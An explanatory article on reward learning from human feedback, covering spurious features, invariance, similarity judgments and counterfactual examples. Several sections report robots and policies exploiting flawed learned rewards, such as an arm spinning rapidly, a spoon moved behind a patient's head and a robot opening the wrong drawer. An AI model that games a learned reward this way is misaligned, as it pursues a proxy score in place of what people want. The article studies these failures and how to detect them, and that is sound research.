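# Teaching a Learner Which Changes Matter to a Reward, Through Similarity Judgments and Counterfactual Examples

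## Rewards, representations and changes that should not matter

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what people want a system to do. People demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm aside, or choose between two pieces of behavior, and an algorithm fits a reward function to that evidence, so no engineer has to write the goal as a formula. The reward function scores behavior by how desirable it is, and the system can then search for behavior with a high score.

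The learner has to find out which properties of behavior the person cares about and how the person trades them off. Somebody waiting for coffee may care whether the mug stays upright and how close it passes to a laptop, but not about the color of the table. The robot's sensors record the irrelevant details too. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated tabletop scene in which 2,037 numbers described a single arm movement, while the simulated person's reward depended on four features: distance to the table, distance to the laptop, distance to a human, and whether the gripper was upright.

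Those four are relevant features, meaning properties that the person's reward depends on. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the reward in the training data but does not affect it. Learning the right features is useful because the same features can serve many rewards. In an example from the same paper, a person wants a full mug kept away from the laptop on some days, and on others wants an espresso kept close to it so that the rest of the table stays free. These rewards are opposites, but both depend on the cup's distance from the laptop. People often can't list the features they use, so a good deal of research is on ways to teach features without naming them.

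### Comparing two trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of states, usually with the actions taken in between, that makes up one piece of behavior. Its reward is commonly the sum of the rewards of its steps. A representation is a learned function, written φ, that turns the raw numerical input into a list of numbers, preferably a short one, from which the system computes the reward.

A preference query asks a person which of two trajectories they prefer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short movie clips and picked one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair dropped out of the data. Turning such answers into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

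P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings. The formula allows for mistakes and makes them more likely when the options are close in value. Training adjusts the reward function to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

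### A mug, a laptop and two explanations

Suppose a robot carries a mug past a laptop, and only the mug's position x along a line matters. The laptop is at x = 1, path A runs at x = 0.2, and path B runs at x = 0.7. A person comparing the two paths tends to prefer A.

One explanation is that the person wants the mug far from the laptop, so the reward is the distance, 1 − x. Another is that the person likes the mug on the left side of the table, so the reward is −x. Here is what each predicts with the laptop first where it was and then at x = 0.

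| Reward | Laptop at | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | x = 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Stay left | x = 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.62 |
| Distance to the laptop | x = 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Stay left | x = 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.62 |

In the first scene, the two rewards differ by exactly 1 on every path to the left of the laptop. This constant cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so no number of comparisons between such paths would help distinguish the two rewards. If the laptop is moved to x = 0, the two rewards rank the paths in opposite order.

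Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even infinitely many comparisons of full trajectories in one fixed environment, all generated exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, leave the reward undetermined in two ways. The reward can change in ways that shift every trajectory's total by the same constant, and it can take any value on transitions that the environment never reaches. For example, a learner that has only seen a table with the laptop at x = 1 has never reached one with the laptop at x = 0. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the counterpart for language models, which is that preference data do not determine any term in the reward that depends only on the prompt.

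One way out that Skalse and colleagues' results suggest is to combine data from several environments. But not every new environment helps. Put the laptop at x = 2 and the distances become 1.8 and 1.3, the gap is 0.5 again, and nothing has changed. With the laptop anywhere to the right of path B the two rewards make identical predictions about A and B. The ranking flips only when the laptop stands left of 0.45, the midpoint between the paths. In between, the two rewards agree on the ranking and differ only in how strong the preference should be, which takes many answers to detect. (The learner could also leave the laptop alone and send the mug past it, to x = 1.5 say. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured what happens without such data, in a simulated feeding robot whose learned reward favored moving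 the spoon behind the patient's head.)

The learner may get no warning of any of this. Some robots estimate how well the features they know explain a person's input, and treat a poor fit as a sign that a feature is missing. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) points out that this check can fail, because the known features can explain the input well even when it refers to something outside the robot's representation. For example, a robot that knows only "stay left" fits every answer about the first scene as well as any reward could.

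In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) ran an experiment close to the laptop example. A robot arm had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup beside it. The teaching signal was a feature trace, a short sequence that runs from a state where the unwanted property is strong to one where it is weak. In one condition the arm moved away from the laptop, and in the other the laptop moved while the arm's motion stayed fixed.

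None of the four models learned from the arm's movements that the feature depended on the laptop. All of them assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had both stood at the start. Only one model learned a feature close to the true one from the traces with the moving laptop. Its input describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so pushing the laptop left looks the same as pulling the arm right. Two graph networks marked off too wide an area, and an older method called FERL, which receives the robot's state and the objects' coordinates, never connected the feature with the laptop. Traces with the moving laptop were therefore necessary here, but they weren't enough for three of the four models. The authors generated the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what traces ordinary users would provide. They plan a user study of how people choose between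 correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

### Invariance, stated exactly

A reward R is invariant to a change g if R(g(τ)) = R(τ) for every trajectory τ. The same definition applies to a representation φ or a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions), with either in place of R.

In the laptop example, the mug's position x and the laptop's position ℓ describe a scene. Sliding the whole table sideways moves the mug and laptop together. The distance |ℓ − x| stays the same, so the laptop reward is invariant to this change, but the value of "stay left" shifts. Sliding only the laptop changes the distance but not the value of "stay left". What the person wants, not the mathematics, determines which invariance is correct.

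Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this explicit for predictors of any kind. They write X(z) for the input as it would have been if some property Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For instance, a program that rates the sentiment of reviews should give the same answer when "Mexican food" becomes "Indian food". In their account, an analyst must judge for each problem whether a dependence is spurious. They say that using a film's genre to predict sentiment may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application. They also note that an ordinary dataset contains only one version of each review, so checking for invariance requires either edited copies or assumptions about what causes what.

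A training penalty can also push a learner toward approximate invariance. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Masked IRL* for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a human. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marked which of the 19 numbers in the state mattered. During training, they added random noise to each of the other numbers in turn and penalized the absolute change in reward, |r(perturbed s) − r(s)|. A weight on this penalty set how much invariance mattered relative to fitting the demonstrations.

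If a representation φ is invariant to a change g, so that φ(g(τ)) = φ(τ), then every reward later computed from φ is also invariant to g. Teaching a representation and not just one reward is appealing because the lesson carries over to new tasks and new people, but it is also risky because mistakes carry over too.

### Two ways to be wrong

A learner can keep a spurious feature, so that its reward changes when it should not, or erase a relevant one, so that its reward stays the same when it should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made this distinction for image classifiers using an oracle, an authority such as a human judge who knows the right answer. A change to the input is a nuisance if the oracle's answer stays the same and semantic if the answer changes. Classifiers were already well known to be too sensitive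 to nuisance changes, and the team found that they were also too invariant to semantic ones. They could replace almost all of an image's visible content without changing any of the network's 1,000 class scores.

"Stay left" makes both errors for a person who cares about the laptop, because it depends on the position of the table and not on the position of the laptop. The two errors often occur separately. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives an example of the first, where size and color correlate perfectly across the comparisons and a reward model reaches zero training error by using color when the person meant size. As an example of the second, Ngui and colleagues tested a preference that applied only when the robot carried an open cup. FERL's input doesn't include whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed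 cups.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, respond to the two errors with two demands, that a representation capture every relevant aspect of the task and that it capture no irrelevant ones. To score a robot's representation, they find the best linear map from it to the person's representation and add up the remaining error over all sequences of states. The score subtracts both this error and a penalty on the number of dimensions. The penalty is only a rough stand-in for the second demand. In the laptop example, it treats "distance to the laptop" and "stay left" alike because each is a single number.

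A reward trained on better data can stop giving weight to a spurious feature, but it can't recover a feature that the representation has erased. If φ gives two trajectories the same numbers, any reward built on φ gives them the same score, and the Bradley-Terry probability is one half however many people prefer the first. The results of Hwang and colleagues fit this. Besides their penalty, they tried setting the supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero. When they knew exactly what was irrelevant, both approaches beat a model without masks. With the language model's fallible guesses, the penalty remained effective but zeroing did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, probably (they think) because it threw away inputs that mattered.

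Reducing one error can also increase the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defenses that made image classifiers less sensitive to small, meaningless changes also made them worse at noticing small changes that alter what the image shows. They studied classifiers, not reward models, but the same risk seems to apply when training a reward model to be invariant. A reward that ignores every change would pass a test that only checks whether it ignores the changes that should not matter.

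### Who knows what is irrelevant

The robot can't learn from more answers about the same scene that the person cares about the laptop and not the left side of the table. Similarity judgments get this information from the user, who sees three runs, with the mug 0.8 to the left of the laptop, 0.8 to its right, and 0.2 to its right, and picks the two that are most alike. With counterfactual examples, a person, or a language model standing in for one, changes a single property of a scene and specifies whether the reward should change too. With designer-imposed variation, an engineer decides before training that some properties, such as table color and lighting, are irrelevant and varies them while keeping the targets fixed. With edge-case environments, an algorithm looks for a scene where the remaining candidate rewards disagree (the laptop at x = 0), and a person says what the robot should do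 there.

Similarity judgments also need varied scenes. If the laptop is always at x = 1 and the mug is always to its left, any two paths differ by exactly the same amount in "distance to the laptop" as in "stay left", so the user's answers would fit both features.

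## How a reward can predict preferences well and still be wrong

The usual way to test a learned reward is to hold out some of the comparisons and count how often the reward ranks the two trajectories as the person did. The held-out pairs normally come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so "stay left" passes this test as long as the laptop is always on the right in them. Tien and colleagues measured how badly a robot can behave after its reward has passed. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward makes few errors on held-out comparisons but leads to poor behavior when a system optimizes it.

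### Accurate rewards and failing robots

The three main tasks ran in simulation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a formula for the true reward, and the team used it to answer the preference queries, so the study involved no human judges. To get behavior of varying quality, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. Comparing every pair of the 324 recordings gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 preference pairs.

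They fitted a small neural network to these answers, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
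|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. On test pairs, the same reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but the training data contained no spinning that fast. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

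### The spoon behind the head

The Feeding robot's error is easiest to see on a line running from front to back through the mouth. Let d be the spoon's position on this line, negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance from the mouth, which on this line is −|d|. In front of the face, −|d| equals d, so moving the spoon from −0.3 to −0.1 raises both by 0.2. Most of the recorded trajectories approached from the front, so they did little to distinguish −|d| from d. Because the held-out trajectories came from the same source, they didn't reveal the difference either.

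Reinforcement learning then looks for whatever behavior scores highest. With d as the reward, a spoon at the mouth scores 0 and a spoon 0.2 behind it scores 0.2, although the true value there is −0.2. The learned reward keeps rising past the mouth, so optimizing it takes the robot out of the region that the data covered. The team checked this by computing how much the learned reward changes when each input number changes slightly. For this coordinate the slope was positive and nearly constant, whereas the slope of a correct reward would turn negative behind the head. (The full reward also counts food eaten, food spilled and force on the person, which may be why many Feeding runs still succeeded.)

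The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a relevant feature here. What is spurious is the learned reward's dependence on its sign.

### Ruling out a failed search

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the learned reward assigned 277 to the first policy and 124 to the second, which fed people properly, while the true reward assigned them −27 and 129. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behavior that the learned reward scored highly, and a better search algorithm would not have fixed the bad policies.

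The check can also show that the policy search failed, rather than the reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the reward learned from the largest dataset assigned 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward, so the search had missed a policy that scored much higher. Tien and colleagues think the learned reward was roughly right because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

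### What made the failure worse

Reacher's true reward depends on five of the 13 numbers the network received. The other eight, such as joint angles and angular velocities, are distractors. Removing all eight improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the network gave velocity a slight positive weight. But a spinning arm can reach velocities far above those in the data, where even a small weight produces a high score. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the error was in a relevant feature.

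Mistaken or missing answers hurt too. One simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and contradicted the true reward in fewer than 3% of pairs. Another never contradicted it but skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. In both cases the policies were far worse than with complete, error-free answers, although test accuracy was as high or higher. I think omitting bad behavior from any dataset is the more worrying problem in practice, because an audit of the labels would find no errors.

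Enlarging the reward network steadily improved performance only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. Hiding information from the reward network hurt performance more. When the network could not observe the food, Feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because it came from a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

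Preference learning failed on Itch Scratching even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no distractors. A scratch depends on a combination of contact, movement since the last contact and limited force. Performance rose sharply when the team added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened. The network already had enough information to compute this feature, but it did not learn to do so from preferences alone.

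### Reward confusion in a grid world

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a benchmark called Confusing Minigrid, for which they chose the spurious features themselves. "Offline" means that the learner can ask only about behavior already recorded. The benchmark has six tasks on a grid of cells. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents usually stop at the goal, still water predicts success, and a learner may reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, a detail such as the goal's position or the key's color matches the right answer in 90% of training environments but not in testing. The team also limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the data, since failures are costly to collect in the real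 world.

The IMPEC method keeps a distribution over the reward network's weights, so it can estimate how uncertain the reward is. It repeatedly picks the recording whose rank should reduce that uncertainty most. A person compares this recording with a few that are already ranked until its place is clear, and the algorithm derives the remaining comparisons. For example, if the person prefers A to B and B to C, the algorithm infers that they prefer A to C. A ranking of 30 recordings without ties therefore supplies 435 comparisons.

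With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava to avoid, and from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid. It made little difference on two of the six tasks. The averages depend mostly on how many training runs learned the wrong goal entirely. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, which is weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.082). IMPEC's questions can only cover recorded behavior, so it would not help if still water and reaching the goal always appeared together in the recordings.

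### Newer and larger reward models

Two studies from 2026 found related failures in other settings. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested whether reward models confuse size with color, using simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In a picking task, a standard reward model that received camera images ranked 83% of familiar pairs correctly, but only 17% after the cubes swapped colors. In a pulling task, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. Scores this far below 50% mean the model mostly ranked by color. But a model that received object sizes and colors as numbers kept 98.7% accuracy in a pushing task.

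Training one image model on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised the swapped-color scores to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling. The scores rose to 96% and 98% when each comparison also included a reason ("the cube is larger") and training made the preference depend on the part of the representation aligned with that reason. This method works only if people can name the feature, and in this experiment a program supplied both the preferences and the reasons.

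Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested general-purpose reward models that score camera images of a robot against a written instruction. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Training on a reward model called Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern. On a real robot arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on task completion.

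Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, however, it did so only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17% of the failures, so the rate for the other failures must have been about 91% (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85). Most of those other failures accomplished little and were easy to recognize.

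Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. When training rewards a policy but penalizes it for moving far from its starting point, the best new policy multiplies each run's original probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of the run's reward. A behavior therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the behavior it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above doing almost nothing, so it became more common even though it did not score higher than success. On a block-stacking task, the team used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would have the same problem. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise them in the other two.

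These experiments extend the 2022 result more than they replicate it, because the tasks and reward models differ. With larger models, the drawer policy improved at its task instead of collapsing into spinning or flailing, which makes the remaining error harder to notice.

For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Spurious features may not fully explain this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reward models can differ greatly in how fast they improve the true reward, for almost any given accuracies, because a policy learns little from a reward model that scores all of the initial policy's outputs nearly equally.

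### How to recognize the failure

The clearest sign that a learned reward is wrong is that it scores the policy trained on it above behavior known to be good. Tien and colleagues used a policy trained on the true reward for this comparison. A practitioner has no formula for the true reward but can use a few successful demonstrations instead. If the demonstrations score higher, the policy search is more likely at fault than the reward. The drawer experiment shows that a rising success rate isn't enough to establish that the reward is right, so it helps to count each kind of failure separately and check whether the reward ranks successes above each kind.

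Another check is to freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this in HalfCheetah for rewards that had been learned alongside a policy. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of questions improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The team suspects that the comparisons had come to cover mostly good behavior, so the reward guided an untrained policy poorly. The slope maps that exposed the Feeding error are also useful. However, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which introduced the version that Tien and colleagues adapted, warns that such methods may miss problems and give a false sense of security.

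### Why more of the same labels help so little

Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised Feeding success from 5.7% to 60.3%, still far short of 99%. Reacher success rose only from 4% to 10%, and its average true reward got worse. In the cube experiments, ten times as many comparisons raised the standard multi-task model's accuracy on swapped colors from 57% to 69% in the picking task. Adding data worked better in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their standard method still failed in some runs with six times IMPEC's comparison data, but with ten times as much, its results became about as consistent as IMPEC's.

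*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a reason for this difference. More data can't separate perfectly correlated features, as with the mug and the laptop, but a lot of data can separate features that are strongly, though not perfectly, correlated. Some recordings in the grid world broke the correlation, so a larger sample contained more of them.

Questions about the policy's own new behavior should be more informative, because they cover the situations that optimization has led it into. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, adding comparisons with ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately changing chosen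 features when collecting preferences, so that the data include cases where features that usually vary together do not.

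## Collecting similarity judgments from people

Researchers use similarity judgments to try to learn which features a person notices, separately from how much each one matters to that person on a given day. Someone whose preference about the mug and the laptop reverses from one day to the next can still group together the runs that pass the laptop at the same distance. A triplet query collects a similarity judgment by showing three items and asking which two are most alike, or which of two is more like the third.

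### Why people compare instead of rating

Asking people to rate how similar two trajectories are from 1 to 10 is simpler than asking for comparisons, but one person's 7 may be another person's 4. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) used online workers' answers to map flags, floor tiles, neckties and letters by similarity. They prefer triplet comparisons because comparing is less tiring than rating and avoids having to reconcile different people's scales. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) adds that rating, unlike comparing, requires people to have conscious access to how similar two things seem. Asking whether two trajectories are similar, yes or no, is no better because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, the person then needs a threshold. The drawback of comparisons is that each answer shows which pair is closer but not by how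 much, so it takes many answers to recover distances.

The program that Tamuz and colleagues wrote receives only an identification number for each image, so everything it learns about similarity comes from people, including things that are not in the pixels. Using only the map of lowercase letters, a simple classifier separated vowels from consonants with 4% errors (the team left out "y"). But people must answer questions about every new object, which costs about 15 cents per object. A robot planning a movement evaluates too many new trajectories to ask people about each one, so it needs a function that computes a position from the raw trajectory.

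### Anchored questions and odd-one-out questions

In an anchored question, a person judges whether B or C is more like a fixed item, A. The answer "B" means d(A, B) < d(A, C), where d(A, B) is the dissimilarity of A and B.

An odd-one-out question has no fixed item. If the person picks A and B as the most alike, C is the odd one out, and d(A, B) is the smallest of the three distances. One answer therefore gives two inequalities:

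d(A, B) < d(A, C) and d(A, B) < d(B, C)

When a person picks A and B as the most similar pair among A, B and C, the answer doesn't show whether C is closer to A or to B. Bobu and colleagues asked this kind of question about robot trajectories and used each answer twice in training, once with A as the anchor and once with B.

In the three runs from the laptop example, the mug is 0.8 to the left of the laptop (far left), 0.8 to its right (far right) and 0.2 to its right (near right).

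| Pair | Difference in distance to the laptop | Difference in position on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Far left and far right | 0 | 1.6 |
| Far left and near right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Far right and near right | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A person who cares about the laptop picks the first pair. Both inequalities hold if dissimilarity means the difference in distance to the laptop and fail if it means the difference in position, so this one answer counts against "stay left" twice. An anchored question about the same runs may reveal less. The person can only guess when the anchor is "near right", because the other two runs are equally dissimilar to it (0.6 each), but has a clear answer when the anchor is "far left".

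For 100 trajectories there are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 possible odd-one-out questions. Any of the three items could be the anchor, so there are 485,100 anchored questions. The workers in Tamuz and colleagues' study answered 50 anchored questions about images in roughly two minutes. At that speed, all 485,100 would take about 320 hours, and people need longer to watch a robot move than to look at an image, so any real study has to use a sample of the questions.

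A question can also include more than three items. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019) asked people to rank several objects by their similarity to an anchor. Ranking four objects gives three comparisons between neighbors in the ranking. The team collected 192,000 answers about food photographs from more than 7,000 people. Answers to five-item questions fitted the resulting map significantly better than answers to three-item questions, and the team suspects that the extra items help people see which property to go by. With over 80,000 answers of each size, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so response times are more useful evidence. They rose only modestly up to seven items, and five-item questions gave a more accurate map for the same total answering time. This advantage is probably smaller for robot clips, which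 people can't take in at a glance.

### Is "alike" a meaningful question?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", from the early 1970s (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that shared properties alone can't determine how similar two things are. Any two things share some property and no two share every property, so "similar" can't mean sharing some property or sharing all of them. Counting shared properties doesn't help. If a property is just a class of objects, then in a world of n objects any two are both in exactly 2^(n−2) classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the class or out of it. All pairs are then equally similar. For some pairs to be more similar than others, some properties have to count for more, and which ones do depends on who is comparing and why.

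One of Goodman's examples is close to an odd-one-out question. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water colored bright red with vegetable dye. The first two seem most alike because both liquids are colorless, but for a thirsty person the acid is the odd one out. Goodman concludes that "is similar to" works like a blank that people fill in differently each time. Once somebody fills it in ("similar in being drinkable"), the word "similar" adds nothing to saying that both are drinkable.

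Psychologists have a more specific objection to turning such judgments into distances. A distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that judged similarity need not have either property. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

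Tversky's alternative describes each item as a set of features. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A and B are the two feature sets, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term covers what a and b share, the second what only a has, and the third what only b has. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that North Korea's own features have a prominence of 2 and China's a prominence of 5, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Comparing North Korea to China subtracts 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, while comparing China to North Korea subtracts 5 + 1 = 6. The first similarity is therefore higher, although the shared features are the same.

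This matters mostly for anchored questions, which have a direction. An odd-one-out question treats its three items alike, which is one reason to prefer it. The asymmetry may be less common than Tversky's examples suggest. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tested a more varied set of items and found no reliable asymmetry. In a second experiment, they found it in some other kinds of comparison, but still not in similarity ratings.

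Tversky also proposed that a feature counts for more when it divides the items on display into groups, which would affect both kinds of question. If he is right, the similarity of A and B depends on what C is, and an answer about A, B and C can't be carried over to other triplets. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists one attempt to repeat this result, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, with a mixed outcome. They found an average effect of 4.75%, as Tversky's theory predicts, but no significant remaining effect that they could attribute to the grouping itself (0.41%). For most purposes it seems reasonable to treat d(A, B) as the same number in every triplet, as long as the wording and setting of the questions stay the same.

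The setting does affect how similar people judge two things to be. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes plenty of evidence for Goodman's argument. People rated a raccoon and a snake as much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets than when the experimenter gave no context. Novices in physics group problems by their surface features, while experts group them by the underlying principle. But Medin and colleagues reply that these shifts are systematic, and that psychologists can study how the process of comparison selects the respects in which people compare things. They also note that different people's ratings agree fairly well, which would be strange if the word "similar" had no content.

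They say a critic of similarity could reply that researchers and participants may share assumptions about what is relevant, and that researchers choose materials in which those properties vary. This is a concern for anyone designing a robot study, because a property that never varies can't affect any answer. If no clip shows whether the cup is open, nobody will group the clips by that property, and the answers will still look stable.

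### What a robot should ask

Goodman was objecting to philosophers who use similarity to explain something else. His argument is less of a problem for a robot that uses similarity questions to learn in what respects people compare things. When someone picks the two runs that pass the laptop at the same distance, the choice is evidence that they had this distance in mind, but only at that moment. The same person may group runs by the tilt of the mug when thinking about spills and by speed when worried about noise. If the robot asks "which two are alike?" without giving a purpose, it may get a mixture of such answers and have no way to separate them.

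Workers in Tamuz and colleagues' study complained about questions that asked only about similarity, and often asked what "similar" meant. For neckties, the team therefore told them that a shopper wanted a tie that was unavailable, and asked which of two others would be the best substitute. For faces, the team suggested asking whom you would be more likely to mistake for a given person at a distance. Workers seemed to enjoy the more specific tasks more, although the team ran no experiment on wording.

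For a robot, asking about too specific a purpose brings back the problem that similarity questions were supposed to solve. Suppose people are asked which run would best substitute for this one when the robot carries a full mug past the laptop. They would group runs that are equally good for that job, and might ignore height above the table, which matters for other jobs. A sensible compromise is to name a range of tasks, such as everything the robot might carry across this table in a week. Bobu and colleagues did something like this in a study with ten users. They described the two features of interest, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, and gave examples of several preferences without favoring any.

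Some users had trouble trading off the two features, height and distance to the laptop. If run A matches run B in height and run C in distance, the person has to decide which feature matters more, and that is partly a preference. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity answers may therefore not be completely independent of preferences. They also concede that explaining the features beforehand almost "engineered" what users would go by, so the study doesn't show what people would do with a familiar robot and no briefing.

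### The THINGS judgments

By far the largest collection of odd-one-out answers in these studies is about everyday objects. It uses THINGS, a database by Hebart and colleagues that covers 1,854 kinds of object. Online workers saw photographs of three different objects and chose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) reports on the first 1,450,119 triplets, which the researchers drew at random from about 1.06 billion possible triplets, a little over 0.1% of the total. The collection later grew to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, or about 380 each on average, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). It still covers less than 0.5% of the possible triplets.

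Such a small fraction can be enough because the objects are redundant. The database contains several tools, insects and weapons, so answers about one hammer-like object help predict answers about another. Hebart and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to the millions of judgments, which summarizes their common patterns in 66 numbers per object without anyone having to list the features beforehand.

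*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses this embedding as a baseline for a newer method. It predicts held-out triplets and also compares the new method's distances with separate similarity ratings for 48 objects. A robot study could make a similar comparison on a small scale to check whether its embedding captures more than how people respond to one type of question.

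No embedding could predict all the answers, because people disagree. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that Hebart and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. The question "Which is the odd one out?" therefore has a meaningful answer for most people most of the time, even though nobody tells them in what respect to compare.

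### How many people, and what to do when they disagree

Anchored questions show similar disagreement. In Tamuz and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 58% of random letter triplets, 65% of floor-tile triplets and 68% of necktie triplets, where coin flips would give 50%. If every question split the crowd in the same proportion, 58% would correspond to a 70–30 split, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and 68% to an 80–20 split. (The team's own estimate of the minority for letters is about 25%, but their calculation leaves out pairs of people who both give the minority answer.)

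Agreement between two people is also lower than the score a perfect embedding would reach. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a study of 30 words in which each person answered 200 anchored questions, for a total of 3,600 answers. A three-dimensional embedding predicted 75% of the held-out answers, the same as the average agreement between participants. If two people agree 75% of the time, answers to a typical question split about 85–15, so an embedding that always predicted the majority answer would be right about 85% of the time.

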